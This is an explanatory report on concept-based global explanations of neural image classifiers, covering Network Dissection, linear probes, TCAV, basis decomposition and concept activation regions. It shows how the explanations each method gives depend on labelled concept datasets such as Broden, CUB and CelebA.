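# Global explanations of neural network classifiers and their dependence on labelled concepts

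## What is a global explanation, and where do labelled concepts come in?

A neural network classifier assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed list of classes. It learns to do this through training, which adjusts millions of numerical weights until the outputs match the labels on the training examples. Reading those weights does not reveal why the classifier labels one photograph a "bedroom" and another a "living room". Explainable AI is the field that tries to find those reasons. A local explanation covers one decision on one input, while a global explanation describes how the model decides a class across many inputs. Many global explanations use words for things people can see, such as "bed" or "striped", and take those words from images that people have labelled.

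The running example here is a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene, among them "bedroom". Many of the founding experiments used such a network: ResNet18, an image classifier with 18 layers, trained on a collection of scene photographs called Places365. It is small and old by the standards of 2026, but its structure is easy to describe. A photograph enters as a grid of pixel values. Each layer computes a new set of numbers, its activations, from the numbers of the layer before. The last hidden layer produces 512 activations, and the output layer combines them into one score per class:

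score for "bedroom" = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w₅₁₂a₅₁₂ + b

The a's are the activations for this photograph, and the w's and b are weights that training has fixed for the class "bedroom". The network computes the same sum with different weights for each of the other 364 classes, rescales the scores into probabilities and assigns the most probable class. The output layer therefore already applies one rule for "bedroom" to every photograph, but the rule is of little use to a person because the 512 activations have no names.

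### Why heatmaps do not add up to a general statement

The usual local explanation of an image classifier is a heatmap. *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (2025) describes this as a colour-coded overlay that shows how much each region of the image matters to the prediction. *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries* (Schnake, Schöppenthau and colleagues, 2026) still presents heatmaps on raw pixels as the standard workflow.

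Heatmaps show where the important features are but not what they represent, as Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) note in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*. If the heatmap for a bedroom photograph is brightest over the bed, most readers will conclude that the network recognised a bed, but the same heatmap would fit a response to the pillows, the texture of the quilt, or a large pale rectangle low in the frame equally well. Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability*, call this kind of explanation implicit, because the heatmap is only a mask over the picture and the viewer has to put the explanation into words.

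Collecting more heatmaps does not produce a global explanation. A pixel-by-pixel average over a thousand bedroom photographs is a blur, because the bed's position varies from one to the next. Someone has to look at every map, decide what the bright region shows and keep a tally. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, give the example of two cat pictures, with the ears brighter in one heatmap than in the other. The two maps do not show how important ears are to the class "cat".

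The tally can be automated, but only if the regions have names. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) reviews several attempts. One, Counterfactual Frequency tables, finds the segments of each image that change the predicted class when altered, then adds up the results by segment name. Another, global saliency, measures the influence of a segment the user specifies beforehand, so it cannot reveal an influential pattern that nobody suspected.

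There is also some doubt about what each map establishes. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) proves that a family of attribution methods can give a feature the same attribution in two models even when one model's output rises with that feature and the other's falls. *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (2026), an audit of one popular heatmap technique, finds that its variants produce similar-looking heatmaps that do not necessarily explain the same thing. A sum of such maps would have both problems.

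A global explanation is a general statement about how a classifier behaves, such as that beds and lamps raise its score for "bedroom". Zhang and colleagues describe a gradual transition between local and global explanations, with explanations of a group of similar inputs in the middle. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (2025) allows a global explanation to cover only a subgroup of the data. This report is concerned with statements that hold across many photographs and that a person can read.

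### Concepts and the images that carry them

*Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives a real example for "bedroom", a weighted sum of 37 terms that begins with +4.2 for bed, −1.5 for coffee table, +1.3 for sky and −1.3 for sofa, and runs down to −0.1 for flower. Each term counts only if the thing it names is present in the photograph. The sum has the same form as the one over 512 activations, but every term now has a name.

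Those names are concepts. A concept, also called an attribute, is a property that people can name and recognise in an input. It can be an object (bed), a part (headboard), a material, a texture, a colour or, for faces, something like "smiling". The concept vocabulary is the full list of concepts that an explanation can use. To find the weight for "bed", a method needs photographs already labelled for whether they contain a bed, but the Places365 training photographs are labelled only with the name of the scene. The usual solution is to run the trained network on a different set of images that people have labelled with concepts, and to compare its outputs or activations with those labels. This second set is called the concept dataset, or the "probe" dataset in Ramaswamy and colleagues' terminology.

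Studies often use the same few concept datasets. The most common one for scenes and objects is Broden, short for Broadly and Densely Labeled Dataset. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, assembled it from five existing collections to attach concept names to parts of a network. They merged synonyms so that every concept corresponds to an English word, removed positional distinctions such as "left" and "top", and kept only labels with at least 10 images. A pixel originally labelled "left front cat leg" is therefore labelled "cat", "leg" and a colour such as "black" in Broden. A program assigned the colour names, and the other labels came from human annotators.

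| Kind of concept | Where the labels come from | Number of concepts | Average number of images per concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | ADE and Pascal-Context | 584 | 491 |
| Scenes | ADE | 468 | 38 |
| Parts of objects | ADE and Pascal-Part | 234 | 854 |
| Textures | Describable Textures Dataset | 47 | 140 |
| Materials | OpenSurfaces | 32 | 1,703 |
| Colours | A program | 11 | 59,250 |

*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), the longer paper on the same work, gives the total as 1,197 concepts. The rows of the table add up to 1,376, presumably because some words occur in more than one category.

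ADE20k, the largest source of Broden's concepts, has about 25,000 images of everyday scenes and 3,169 different labels, 476 of them for parts of objects. In *Semantic Understanding of Scenes through the ADE20K Dataset*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2016) had a single expert annotator outline and name everything in each picture. The annotator had no fixed word list and instead kept a dictionary, adding to it whenever something new appeared. By the end, this still happened about once in every 300 outlined segments.

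To check consistency, the same annotator labelled 61 of the images again six months later. On average, 82.4% of the pixels got the same label. The differences on the rest were split almost evenly among imprecise outlines, objects missing from one of the two rounds, and different names for the same thing, such as "car" and "truck". Two outside annotators with experience in image labelling also worked on 20 images. Their labels differed from the original annotator's on 58.5% and 75% of the pixels, largely because they outlined far fewer objects. Relying on one person's habits makes the dataset consistent, but it also means that the labelled contents of a picture depend to some extent on what that person chose to outline.

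In this literature, "Pascal" means the images of a 2010 object detection contest, with denser labels added afterwards. The contest had 20 object classes, which cover only 29.3% of the pixels. For *The Role of Context for Object Detection and Semantic Segmentation*, Mottaghi, Chen and colleagues labelled every pixel of 10,103 images. Six in-house annotators worked for three months, starting from 80 labels and adding new ones where none fitted, until there were 540 categories. At three to five minutes per image, the labelling took roughly 500 to 850 hours. *Detect What You Can* (2014), by Chen, Mottaghi and colleagues, added outlines of object parts, such as the head, torso and legs of an animal. The amount of labelling required is a recurring complaint about concept-based explanation, and *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence* (2025) repeats it as a reason to look for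 less laborious methods.

Two more datasets cover narrower fields. CUB contains 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. Wah, Branson and colleagues, in *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*, took its 312 yes-or-no attributes from an online tool for identifying birds. The attributes form 28 groups, such as belly colour, which has 15 options. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, labelled the attributes in each photograph. Wah and colleagues warn that these labels contain more error and personal judgement than the species names.

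CelebA contains 202,599 photographs of 10,177 celebrities, each labelled with 40 attributes, from "eyeglasses" and "bald" to "pointy nose" and "attractive". Liu, Luo and colleagues (2014), in *Deep Learning Face Attributes in the Wild*, report only that a professional labelling company did the labelling. *Fairness GAN* (2018) quotes a fuller description, which says the labellers were 50 paid participants aged 20 to 30, recruited in mainland China over three months.

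These labels are not always reliable. For *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values*, Wu, Bezold and colleagues (2022) had two people independently label 1,000 CelebA faces. The two agreed on at least 95% of the faces for only 12 of the 40 attributes. They differed on 3 faces for "eyeglasses", 377 for "attractive" and 512 for "high cheekbones", the last of which is no better than tossing a coin. Wu and colleagues then checked CelebA's own labels for the 12 consistent attributes against an agreed judgement. Of 500 faces labelled bald, 43.4% were not bald by that judgement, while 0.41% of the faces labelled not bald were wrong. Some of the errors for necklaces and neckties may arise because the original annotators saw more of the picture than the cropped face, but that is unlikely to explain the errors for baldness. In an explanation based on these labels, "bald" therefore means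 what CelebA labels as bald, which may differ from what the reader takes it to mean.

Only Broden was made for explaining networks. The labels in the other collections were chosen for training and testing systems that outline objects, identify birds or recognise facial attributes.

### Three claims under one name

Papers use "global explanation" for at least three different claims, and the evidence for one does not carry over to the others.

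*Part of the network responds to a concept.* A single unit in a late layer of the scene classifier might activate strongly wherever a bed appears in the picture. Network Dissection (Bau and colleagues) looks for such matches, which describe what the network represents. As Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) point out in *ELUDE*, labelling a part of the network does not show how that part contributes to the final prediction, or whether it contributes at all. The bed unit might, for example, have a weight near zero in the "bedroom" score and contribute to some other class instead.

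One kind of global explanation claims that a class score is sensitive to a concept. For example, the score for "bedroom" might rise if the activations shift slightly in the direction typical of pictures with beds. Kim and colleagues introduced TCAV to test for this sensitivity, and their best-known example is the effect of "striped" on the class "zebra". A positive result links the concept to the class but doesn't show how many decisions the concept accounts for, since the score may also be sensitive to many other things.

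*A rule over concepts reproduces the decisions.* The 37-term sum for "bedroom" is an example. Given only a list of what is in a photograph, the rule should predict the same class as the network. Its success is easy to measure as fidelity, the share of photographs on which the rule and the network agree. But they can agree for different reasons. If bedrooms in the concept dataset nearly always contain both beds and curtains, a rule about beds will agree with a network that relies on the curtains.

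A sentence such as "the model recognises bedrooms by their beds" could be based on just one of these, but a reader would probably take it to mean all three.

### The dependence on labels

Whichever claim a method supports, it compares the network with labels, and this causes two difficulties.

The method can name only what someone has labelled. Bau and colleagues acknowledged in 2017 that their method "works only as well as the underlying data set". A unit that responds to something recognisable but missing from Broden gets a poor score and looks uninterpretable. A rule over concepts has the same limitation. If the network relies on wallpaper and nobody has labelled wallpaper, the fitting procedure will leave that part of the behaviour unexplained or assign it to a labelled concept that often occurs with wallpaper. The usable vocabulary is often much smaller than the official one because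 rare concepts have too few examples. For *ELUDE*, Ramaswamy and colleagues kept only the object and part concepts that appear in at least 150 of their ADE20k training images, which left 112. Kim and colleagues let users define a concept with a small set of example pictures, in some experiments 30 from a search engine. This makes the vocabulary easier to extend, but a person still has to think of the concept first.

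The other difficulty is that the result depends on the labelled images used to compute it. The weight of +4.2 for "bed" summarises how the network's outputs relate to the label "bed" in one particular set of photographs. If we added a few hundred photographs of hospital wards and furniture showrooms, which contain beds but which the network does not classify as bedrooms, the weight would probably fall, although the network would be the same. The concept dataset should therefore ideally resemble the images on which the network was trained or will be used. Ramaswamy and colleagues observe that, in practice, the choice has depended almost entirely on which datasets happen to have concept labels.

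## How do methods turn labelled concepts into an explanation of a class?

The methods below all analyse a trained network without changing its weights. Each runs labelled images through the network, records the activations at one layer and searches them for a pattern associated with a label. The pattern may be the activity of one unit, a weighted sum over many units, or a region of activation space. Turning this pattern into a statement about a class requires a further step, which Network Dissection mostly leaves out.

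### Matching single units to labelled outlines

Network Dissection examines units in convolutional layers, the standard building block of image classifiers at the time. Each unit applies the same small filter at every position in the picture, so its output is a grid of activations, called an activation map. In ResNet18, each of the 512 activations in the "bedroom" sum is the average of one of the 512 maps in the last convolutional layer.

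Bau and colleagues treat each unit as a crude outlining program and check its outlines against those in Broden. For one unit and the concept "bed", the steps are:

1. Run every Broden image through the network and store the unit's activation maps.
2. Find the threshold that only 0.5% of the unit's activations exceed, counting every position in every image.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of the labelled picture and mark the pixels where it exceeds the threshold.
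4. Compare the marked pixels with those labelled "bed".

Labels play no part until step 4, which computes a measure called intersection over union:

IoU = (pixels both marked and labelled "bed") ÷ (pixels marked, labelled "bed", or both)

Both counts cover the whole dataset, except for images with no labels of the relevant category (objects, in the case of "bed"). Suppose the unit marks 1,000 pixels, the annotators labelled 4,000 pixels as bed, and 500 pixels are in both groups. The IoU is then 500 ÷ 4,500, or 0.11. Bau and colleagues count a unit as a detector for a concept if the IoU is above 0.04, and if several concepts pass, they name the unit after the one with the highest IoU. They summarise a layer by its number of unique detectors, which is the number of different concepts its units are named after.

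A unit's name depends on the 0.5% threshold as well as on the unit itself. In the longer paper on Network Dissection, Zhou and colleagues show one unit that responds to horses and another that responds to paintings, but with a looser threshold, the best match for both is the colour brown. The vocabulary can also be too coarse. A unit that responds to the legs of wooden stools, for example, would overlap poorly with "chair".

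Bau and colleagues tested whether single units match labelled concepts better than random mixtures of units do. With 1,197 concepts to choose from, any mixture might match one of them, and earlier research had reported that random mixtures looked as meaningful as single units. The test used the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, here trained on scenes. A random rotation of the activation space replaced each unit with a mixture of all 256. The rotation loses no information, because the next layer could undo it, but the number of unique detectors fell by 80%. Partial rotations caused smaller drops.

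Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on two AlexNets, one trained on Places365 and the other on ImageNet, a large collection of object photographs, and interpretability fell in both. They also retrained the upper layers of the Places365 network, which reached 51.7% accuracy on rotated activations and 51.9% on the original ones. Single units therefore match words better than random directions do, but a network can classify almost as well without such units.

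Bau and colleagues also asked people to check the names given to units. Workers on Mechanical Turk saw 15 images with a unit's most active regions highlighted and decided whether a phrase described most of them. The phrase came either from Network Dissection or from a person who had described the unit earlier.

| Convolutional layer of AlexNet | Units with a valid human description | Raters accepted the human description | Raters accepted Network Dissection's name |
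|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 of 96 | 82% | 37% |
| 2 | 126 of 256 | 76% | 56% |
| 3 | 247 of 384 | 83% | 54% |
| 4 | 258 of 384 | 82% | 59% |
| 5 | 194 of 256 | 91% | 71% |

The percentages cover only the units in the second column. Bau and colleagues attribute the poor first-layer result to the labels, because Broden's colours and textures describe only a minority of the units there. Even in the fifth layer, raters accepted 75% of the object names but only 39% of the texture names, according to Zhou and colleagues' breakdown.

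This check can also accept names that are too broad, because raters see only images on which the unit is highly active. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) gives the example of a unit that responds to pets, in a dataset of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. Raters would see only the dogs and the cat, which "animal" fits as well as "pet" does. The IoU is 1 for "pet" but only 0.5 for "animal", because IoU also counts the three animals that left the unit inactive. The 71% may therefore include some names that are too broad.

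IoU is a fairly sound measure. Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 measures by randomly deleting half of a concept's correct labels, or by adding as many wrong labels as there were correct ones. IoU was one of only five measures whose scores reliably fell in both cases. However, for units whose meaning was already known, a plain correlation between activations and labels was better at identifying the right concept, scoring 0.88 on average against 0.81 for IoU, where 1 is perfect. This is probably because IoU reduces activations to "on" and "off", which discards information.

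In *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023), the philosopher Timo Freiesleben objects that Bau and colleagues do not justify their cut-off of 0.04 and that even their best examples reach only about 0.3. In ResNet, the network with the most detectors, only a small fraction of units pass, and only about a quarter of the concepts match any unit. Some of those concepts match many units, with up to 37 for "airplane". Freiesleben argues that a unit represents a concept only if it is active when the concept is present and removing it damages the network's ability to use the concept. Network Dissection tests only the first condition.

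The scores are low partly because a unit marks only 0.5% of all positions. If beds fill 5% of the same pictures, the IoU for "bed" cannot exceed 0.1, however selective the unit is. But this limit does not justify the cut-off for smaller concepts. If a concept covers the same area as the unit marks, an IoU of 0.04 means that about 92% of the marked pixels lie outside the concept, so it would be misleading to call the unit a detector. Comparisons between networks are more reliable, since Bau and colleagues found that the ranking of networks stayed the same when they changed the cut-off.

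Zhou and colleagues link named units to a class by multiplying each unit's activation by its weight for the predicted class and listing the named units with the largest products. For one photograph classified as "gardening", the list was person, arm, plate and potted plant. In another photograph of gardening, which the classifier mistook for "cutting vegetables", a unit named "table" had responded to the ground. These explanations are local. Sorting the named units by their weights alone would give a global explanation, but it would still contain every doubtful name.

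### Combining units: linear probes and Net2Vec

A network may need to distinguish far more concepts than a layer has units, so Fong and Vedaldi (2018) expect concepts to be spread over combinations of units. In *Net2Vec*, they train a linear probe to represent each concept by a list of weights, one per unit.

To train a probe for "bed", one first averages each unit's activation map into a single number, ā. The probe then calculates

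probability of "bed" = σ(w₁ā₁ + w₂ā₂ + … + w_Kā_K + b)

where K is the number of units in the layer and σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Training compares this probability with the label on each photograph and adjusts the w's and b to reduce the error. The network's own weights stay fixed. Because most photographs contain no bed, Fong and Vedaldi draw photographs with and without beds equally often. They then measure the probe's accuracy on a balanced set of photographs that it has not seen. Labels enter both in training and in testing, but a yes or no for the whole picture is enough.

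Fong and Vedaldi also train a version that outlines the concept by computing a weighted sum of the thresholded maps at every position. This version needs pixel labels, which were available for only 682 of the 1,189 Broden concepts they used.

They applied both versions to an AlexNet trained on ImageNet and compared the combinations with the best single unit for each concept. In the last convolutional layer, the combination was at least as good at deciding whether a concept was present for 88.1% of concepts, and at outlining it for 75.7%. Of the 133 concepts for which the yes-or-no probe did worse than a single unit, 103 had at most 20 positive training examples. With so few examples, the probe overfits to incidental features of those pictures.

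A combination can use only some of a layer's units. Outlining performance peaked at about 8 units for parts and materials, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions* (2023) therefore uses a 16-unit version of Net2Vec as one of its baselines. A single unit can also help represent several concepts. For example, one unit in the last convolutional layer responds to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows, for which Broden has no single label.

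These results are consistent with the rotation experiment because the two studies tested different kinds of combinations. In the rotation experiment, Bau and colleagues found that single units matched labelled concepts better than random combinations of units did. Fong and Vedaldi trained their combinations to fit the labels, and these usually matched the concepts better than single units.

The weights for a concept also define a direction in activation space, and the angle between two concepts' directions shows how similar their probes are. The closest directions to "bedroom" were headboard (0.90, where 1 means the same direction), bed (0.85), pillow (0.84) and footboard (0.82). These similarities do not explain one of the network's classes, because the network was trained to recognise objects and "bedroom" is another Broden label with its own probe. Probes for "headboard" and "bedroom"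 would probably be similar whenever the two labels tend to occur on the same photographs.

### Testing a class score with TCAV

A probe shows that a layer's activations carry information about beds. Whether the network uses this information is a separate matter, and TCAV addresses part of it by measuring how a class score changes in the concept's direction. Kim and colleagues proceed as follows for the concept "striped" and the class "zebra":

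1. Collect pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures.
2. Run both sets through the network and record the activations at one layer.
3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The CAV is the direction at right angles to the boundary between them, pointing towards the striped side.
4. For each photograph of a zebra, calculate how quickly the "zebra" score would rise if the activations moved slightly along the CAV.
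5. Report the share of zebra photographs for which the score would rise.

The method uses labels at step 1, where someone chooses the striped pictures, and at step 4, which needs photographs labelled "zebra", but nobody has to outline anything in the images.

The quantity in step 4 is a directional derivative, which Kim and colleagues call the conceptual sensitivity. Its calculation starts from the gradient, a list with one entry per activation, each stating how fast the class score rises as that activation increases. Multiplying the gradient by the CAV entry by entry and adding up the products gives the sensitivity:

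S(x) = gradient of the "zebra" score at photograph x · CAV

TCAV score = (number of zebra photographs with S(x) > 0) ÷ (number of zebra photographs)

Take a layer with only two activations, a CAV of (0.6, 0.8) and five photographs of zebras:

| Photograph | Gradient | Calculation | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0.5) | 0.6 + 0.4 | 1.0 |
| 2 | (−1, 1) | −0.6 + 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 3 | (0.5, −1) | 0.3 − 0.8 | −0.5 |
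| 4 | (2, −1) | 1.2 − 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 5 | (−1, −0.5) | −0.6 − 0.4 | −1.0 |

Three of the five sensitivities are positive, so the TCAV score is 3/5, or 0.6. Because the score uses only the signs, photograph 2 counts as much as photograph 1. The average sensitivity is just 0.02, so a score above one half does not show that stripes have much effect on the class overall.

The TCAV score also depends on the choice of layer. In the last hidden layer of ResNet18, the "bedroom" score is a weighted sum of the activations, so its gradient is the list of weights, which is the same for every photograph. All the sensitivities are therefore equal, and the TCAV score from a single CAV can only be 0 or 1. Intermediate scores arise in earlier layers, where the gradient varies between photographs.

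A CAV always exists, even for a meaningless concept such as a random selection of pictures labelled "striped". Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure with new random pictures, typically 500 times, and use a two-sided t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5, the value expected from a meaningless CAV. In one layer of the classifier GoogLeNet, "dotted" had a high score for "zebra", but the test eliminated it.

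A small effect can pass the test. If the scores from 500 runs averaged 0.52 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the average would be more than four standard errors above 0.5 and would pass easily. Readers therefore need the score as well as the test result.

The scores can vary a good deal between runs. If a different set of random pictures in the worked example had produced the CAV (0.8, 0.6), about 16 degrees from the first, the sensitivity for photograph 2 would change from 0.2 to −0.2. The TCAV score would fall to 2/5, and stripes would appear to count against "zebra" more often than for it.

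In *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) study this problem mathematically and in experiments on images, tables, text, and models that combine images with text. They find that the variance of the CAV falls roughly as 1/N, where N is the number of random examples in each run. In most of their experiments, however, the variance of the TCAV score stayed about the same as N grew. They attribute this largely to inputs with a sensitivity near zero, because a tiny change in the CAV can reverse the sign of that sensitivity. Averaging the scores from several independent runs divides the variance by the number of runs. For a fixed supply of random examples, they therefore recommend several runs of modest size over a single large one.

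Repeated runs cannot correct a poor choice of concept pictures. Freiesleben gives the example of a concept dataset in which basketballs are the only orange objects. The resulting CAV might represent "orange" instead of "basketball", and it would do so in every run. Kim and colleagues' method can make a concept more specific by replacing the random pictures with pictures of rival concepts. For example, a CAV that separates stripes from dots and meshes tests whether stripes matter more than those textures, rather than whether stripes matter at all. Many published TCAV scores come from this narrower test.

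The best evidence for TCAV comes from an experiment in which Kim and colleagues had a good idea of the right answer. They trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions written in the image, and varied how often the caption was wrong. A network could learn to use the picture, the caption or both. They then tested each network on pictures without captions. Accuracy would stay high only if the network used the picture. The TCAV scores for the picture and the caption closely matched these results for cabs and cucumbers. When 50 people tried to judge from heatmaps which of the two was more important, they were right 52% of the time, about the same as guessing.

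In existing networks, TCAV linked red to "fire engine", arms to "dumbbell" and the concept "female" to "apron". In a model that grades diabetic eye disease, one type of aneurysm had a fairly high score for the mild grade, although doctors associate it with a more severe one. The model often mistook mild cases for moderate ones, and this link is a plausible cause. These examples are less conclusive than the caption experiment because nobody knew the correct scores in advance.

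### Splitting a class's weights into concepts

TCAV tests concepts one at a time. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Basis Decomposition for Visual Explanation*, instead take the rule that the network applies in its output layer and divide it among many concepts at once. For "bedroom", this rule is the list of 512 weights, which can be treated as a single vector w. They write it as

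w = s₁q₁ + s₂q₂ + … + sₙqₙ + r

where each q is the direction of a labelled concept, each s is a positive number giving the amount of that concept, and r is the residual, the part of w left over.

The q's come from linear probes, which are trained on the labels. Zhou and colleagues used 660 of Broden's object and part concepts. They shrank the labelled outlines to the size of the activation maps and trained each probe to predict whether its concept was present at each position. They used 20 negative examples for every positive one and repeatedly added negatives that the probe had got wrong. They then rescaled each probe's weights to a standard length, since the original length depends on how the probe was trained.

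The decomposition needs no further labels. It begins with the concept that leaves the smallest residual and keeps adding whichever concept reduces the residual most. After each addition, it recalculates all the amounts. Zhou and colleagues require these to stay positive because they consider a negative amount of a concept harder to understand. Ramaswamy and colleagues later allowed negative weights in *ELUDE*, which lets labelled concepts explain more of the model.

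A small example with invented numbers shows how the result depends on the vocabulary. Let the "bedroom" weights be (4, 3, 2), the direction for "bed" (1, 0, 0) and the direction for "curtain" (0.6, 0.8, 0). If only "bed" has labels, the best fit is

(4, 3, 2) = 4 × bed + (0, 3, 2)

If "curtain" has labels too, the best fit becomes

(4, 3, 2) = 1.75 × bed + 3.75 × curtain + (0, 0, 2)

The amount of "bed" has dropped by more than half, although the network is the same, because the two directions overlap and the earlier amount had included part of what "curtain" describes better. The remaining (0, 0, 2) is at right angles to both concepts, so no combination of them can explain it.

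To explain a single photograph, the method multiplies both sides by the photograph's activations. The class score splits exactly into one contribution per concept, a contribution from the residual and the constant b. For one photograph classified as "living room", the largest named contributions were wall (24.8%), sofa (9.3%) and table (6.25%), while the residual accounted for 40.2%. Each contribution also has its own heatmap, so a viewer can check whether the "sofa" part of the score comes from the sofa.

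The decompositions sometimes reveal odd dependencies. The network VGG16 correctly classified one photograph as "crosswalk" with a contribution from "airplane", and another as "market" with a contribution from "sofa". For every network Zhou and colleagues examined, the decomposition of "shoe shop" included "shoe", but AlexNet's also included "glass" and "check-in desk", while VGG16's included "boot" and "price tag". Such comparisons need some caution because AlexNet had the least accurate concept probes of the four networks tested, scoring 0.625 on a scale where 1 is perfect, against 0.804 for ResNet50. Some of the stranger concepts may come from the probes and not from the network's rule for the class.

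Zhou and colleagues had Mechanical Turk workers compare these explanations with heatmaps and with explanations from Network Dissection. On average, the workers found the new explanations more reasonable. This shows that people find the explanations plausible, but the workers could not tell whether the explanations were correct.

The residual is the method's most useful feature for judging how much labelled concepts can explain. It keeps the decomposition exact and measures the part that the labelled concepts leave unexplained. For ResNet50 on scenes, the mean residual was 65.9%, even with 660 concepts. Zhou and colleagues warn that a larger vocabulary might never reduce it to zero, since a network may rely on visual features that match no human concept.

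### When a concept is not one direction

Probes, CAVs and the concept vectors in the decomposition all assume that a flat boundary in activation space can separate inputs with a concept from inputs without it. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Concept Activation Regions*, argue that there is no reason to expect this, because the network was trained to separate classes, without concept labels. Their example is a network that distinguishes tigers, lions, cows and zebras.

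Suppose a layer with two activations places tigers near (1, 1), zebras near (−1, −1), lions near (1, −1) and cows near (−1, 1). A straight line can separate any one of these animals from the other three. But no straight line can separate the tigers and zebras from the lions and cows, because the striped animals are at opposite corners. A linear probe for "striped" would therefore fail, even though striped and plain animals occupy clearly different places.

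Crabbé and van der Schaar replace the assumption of one direction with a weaker one, that inputs close together in activation space should usually agree on whether the concept is present. A concept can then occupy several separate clusters. To find them, the method takes positive and negative examples and measures how close a new input's activations are to each set. The measure of closeness is a function called a kernel, which is large for nearby points and small for distant ones. A simple version is

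density at h = (average closeness of h to the positive examples) − (average closeness of h to the negative examples)

The density is positive around tigers and zebras and negative around lions and cows. In practice, Crabbé and van der Schaar train a support vector classifier, which uses the same kernel but keeps only some of the examples. The concept activation region, or CAR, is the part of the space that this classifier assigns to the concept.

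Concept activation regions (CARs) were substantially more accurate than linear classifiers on new examples of handwritten digits, heartbeat recordings and the bird photographs in CUB, especially in the later layers. The comparison used 200 positive and 200 negative examples for each concept. CARs also give the same result after a rotation of the activation space, provided the kernel depends only on distance. Network Dissection lost most of its detectors under such a rotation because it examines one unit at a time.

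A curved boundary has no single direction at right angles to it, so the TCAV calculation no longer applies directly. Crabbé and van der Schaar propose another score, TCAR, the share of a class's images whose activations fall inside the concept's region. If 90 of 100 zebra photographs fall inside the "striped" region, the score is 0.9. They report that TCAR correlates much more strongly than TCAV with the share of images in each class that people had labelled with the concept. The correlation was 0.86 for TCAR and 0.52 for TCAV on the birds, and 1.00 and 0.60 on the digits.

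This comparison favours TCAR almost by construction. If the concept classifier made no errors, TCAR would equal the share of the class's images labelled with the concept, however the network used that concept. TCAV measures whether strengthening the concept would raise the class score. It might not, even for a feature that every zebra has, because the network could ignore that feature. TCAR's more accurate classifier does detect concepts better. But TCAR never uses the class score, so it cannot replace TCAV for linking a concept to the network's output.

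### What each method needs and what it supports

The table compares the methods by the labels they require and by the kind of claim their output can support.

| Method | What people must label | Output | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network Dissection | Outlines of concepts, pixel by pixel | A name and an IoU score for each unit | Part of the network responds to a concept |
| Linear probes and Net2Vec | Presence or absence of a concept in each image, or outlines for the outlining version | A weight for each unit and the probe's accuracy | Part of the network responds to a concept, where the part is a combination of units |
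| TCAV | Example pictures of a concept, and images of the class | The share of class images whose score would rise in the concept's direction | A class score is sensitive to a concept |
| Interpretable Basis Decomposition | Outlines of concepts | An amount of each concept for each class, and a residual | A rule over concepts reproduces the class score, but only together with the unnamed residual |
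| CAR | Examples with and without a concept, and images of the class | A region for each concept and the share of class images inside it | Part of the network responds to a concept, which may occupy several clusters |

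## Does the explanation change when the labelled dataset changes?

In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy and colleagues explained the same classifier twice, each time using a different dataset of images labelled with concepts. The two explanations had little in common.

### One classifier, two concept datasets

Ramaswamy and colleagues explained the ResNet18 scene classifier from the running example using two concept datasets from Broden, ADE20k (19,733 images) and Pascal (10,103 images). They used 60% of each dataset to compute explanations and the rest for tuning and testing.

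They first fitted a rule over concepts, like the 37-term sum for "bedroom". Logistic regression fits the weights to reproduce the classifier's prediction, using only the labelled concepts in each image. A penalty on large weights keeps the rule short. The table shows the concepts with the largest weights for five of the paper's ten randomly chosen classes.

| Class | Explanation from ADE20k | Explanation from Pascal |
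|---|---|---|
| Hockey arena | grandstand, goal, ice rink, scoreboard | plaything, road |
| Corn field | field, plant, sky, streetlight | tyre, sky, dog, water, signboard |
| Bedroom | bed, cup, tapestry, lamp, blind | bed, frame, wood, sofa, bedclothes |
| Legislative chamber | seat, chair, pedestal, flag, witness stand | microphone, book, paper |
| Tree farm | tree, hedge, land, path, pole | tree, tent, sheep, mountain, rock |

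The two lists share only one word for eight of the ten classes (counting "shelf" and "shelves" as different words) and none for the other two, the hockey arena and the legislative chamber.

Some of these differences may be due to chance. The Pascal rules came from about 6,060 images, an average of 17 for each of the 365 classes, and there were probably fewer than that of hockey arenas. Two random halves of Pascal might also have produced rather different lists, but the experiment didn't test this. The datasets also use different words for some of the same things, such as "autobus" in ADE20k and "bus" in Pascal.

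Network Dissection gave similar results. Of the 512 units in the network's last convolutional layer, 123 passed the IoU threshold of 0.04 on both datasets, and 60 of these received very different labels. Unit 239 was labelled "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal. Unit 257 was labelled "tent" with ADE20k (IoU 0.042) and "bus" with Pascal (IoU 0.279). The count of 60 depends on judgements about which labels are similar, such as "plant" and "potted plant", and an earlier version of the supplement gave the count as 69.

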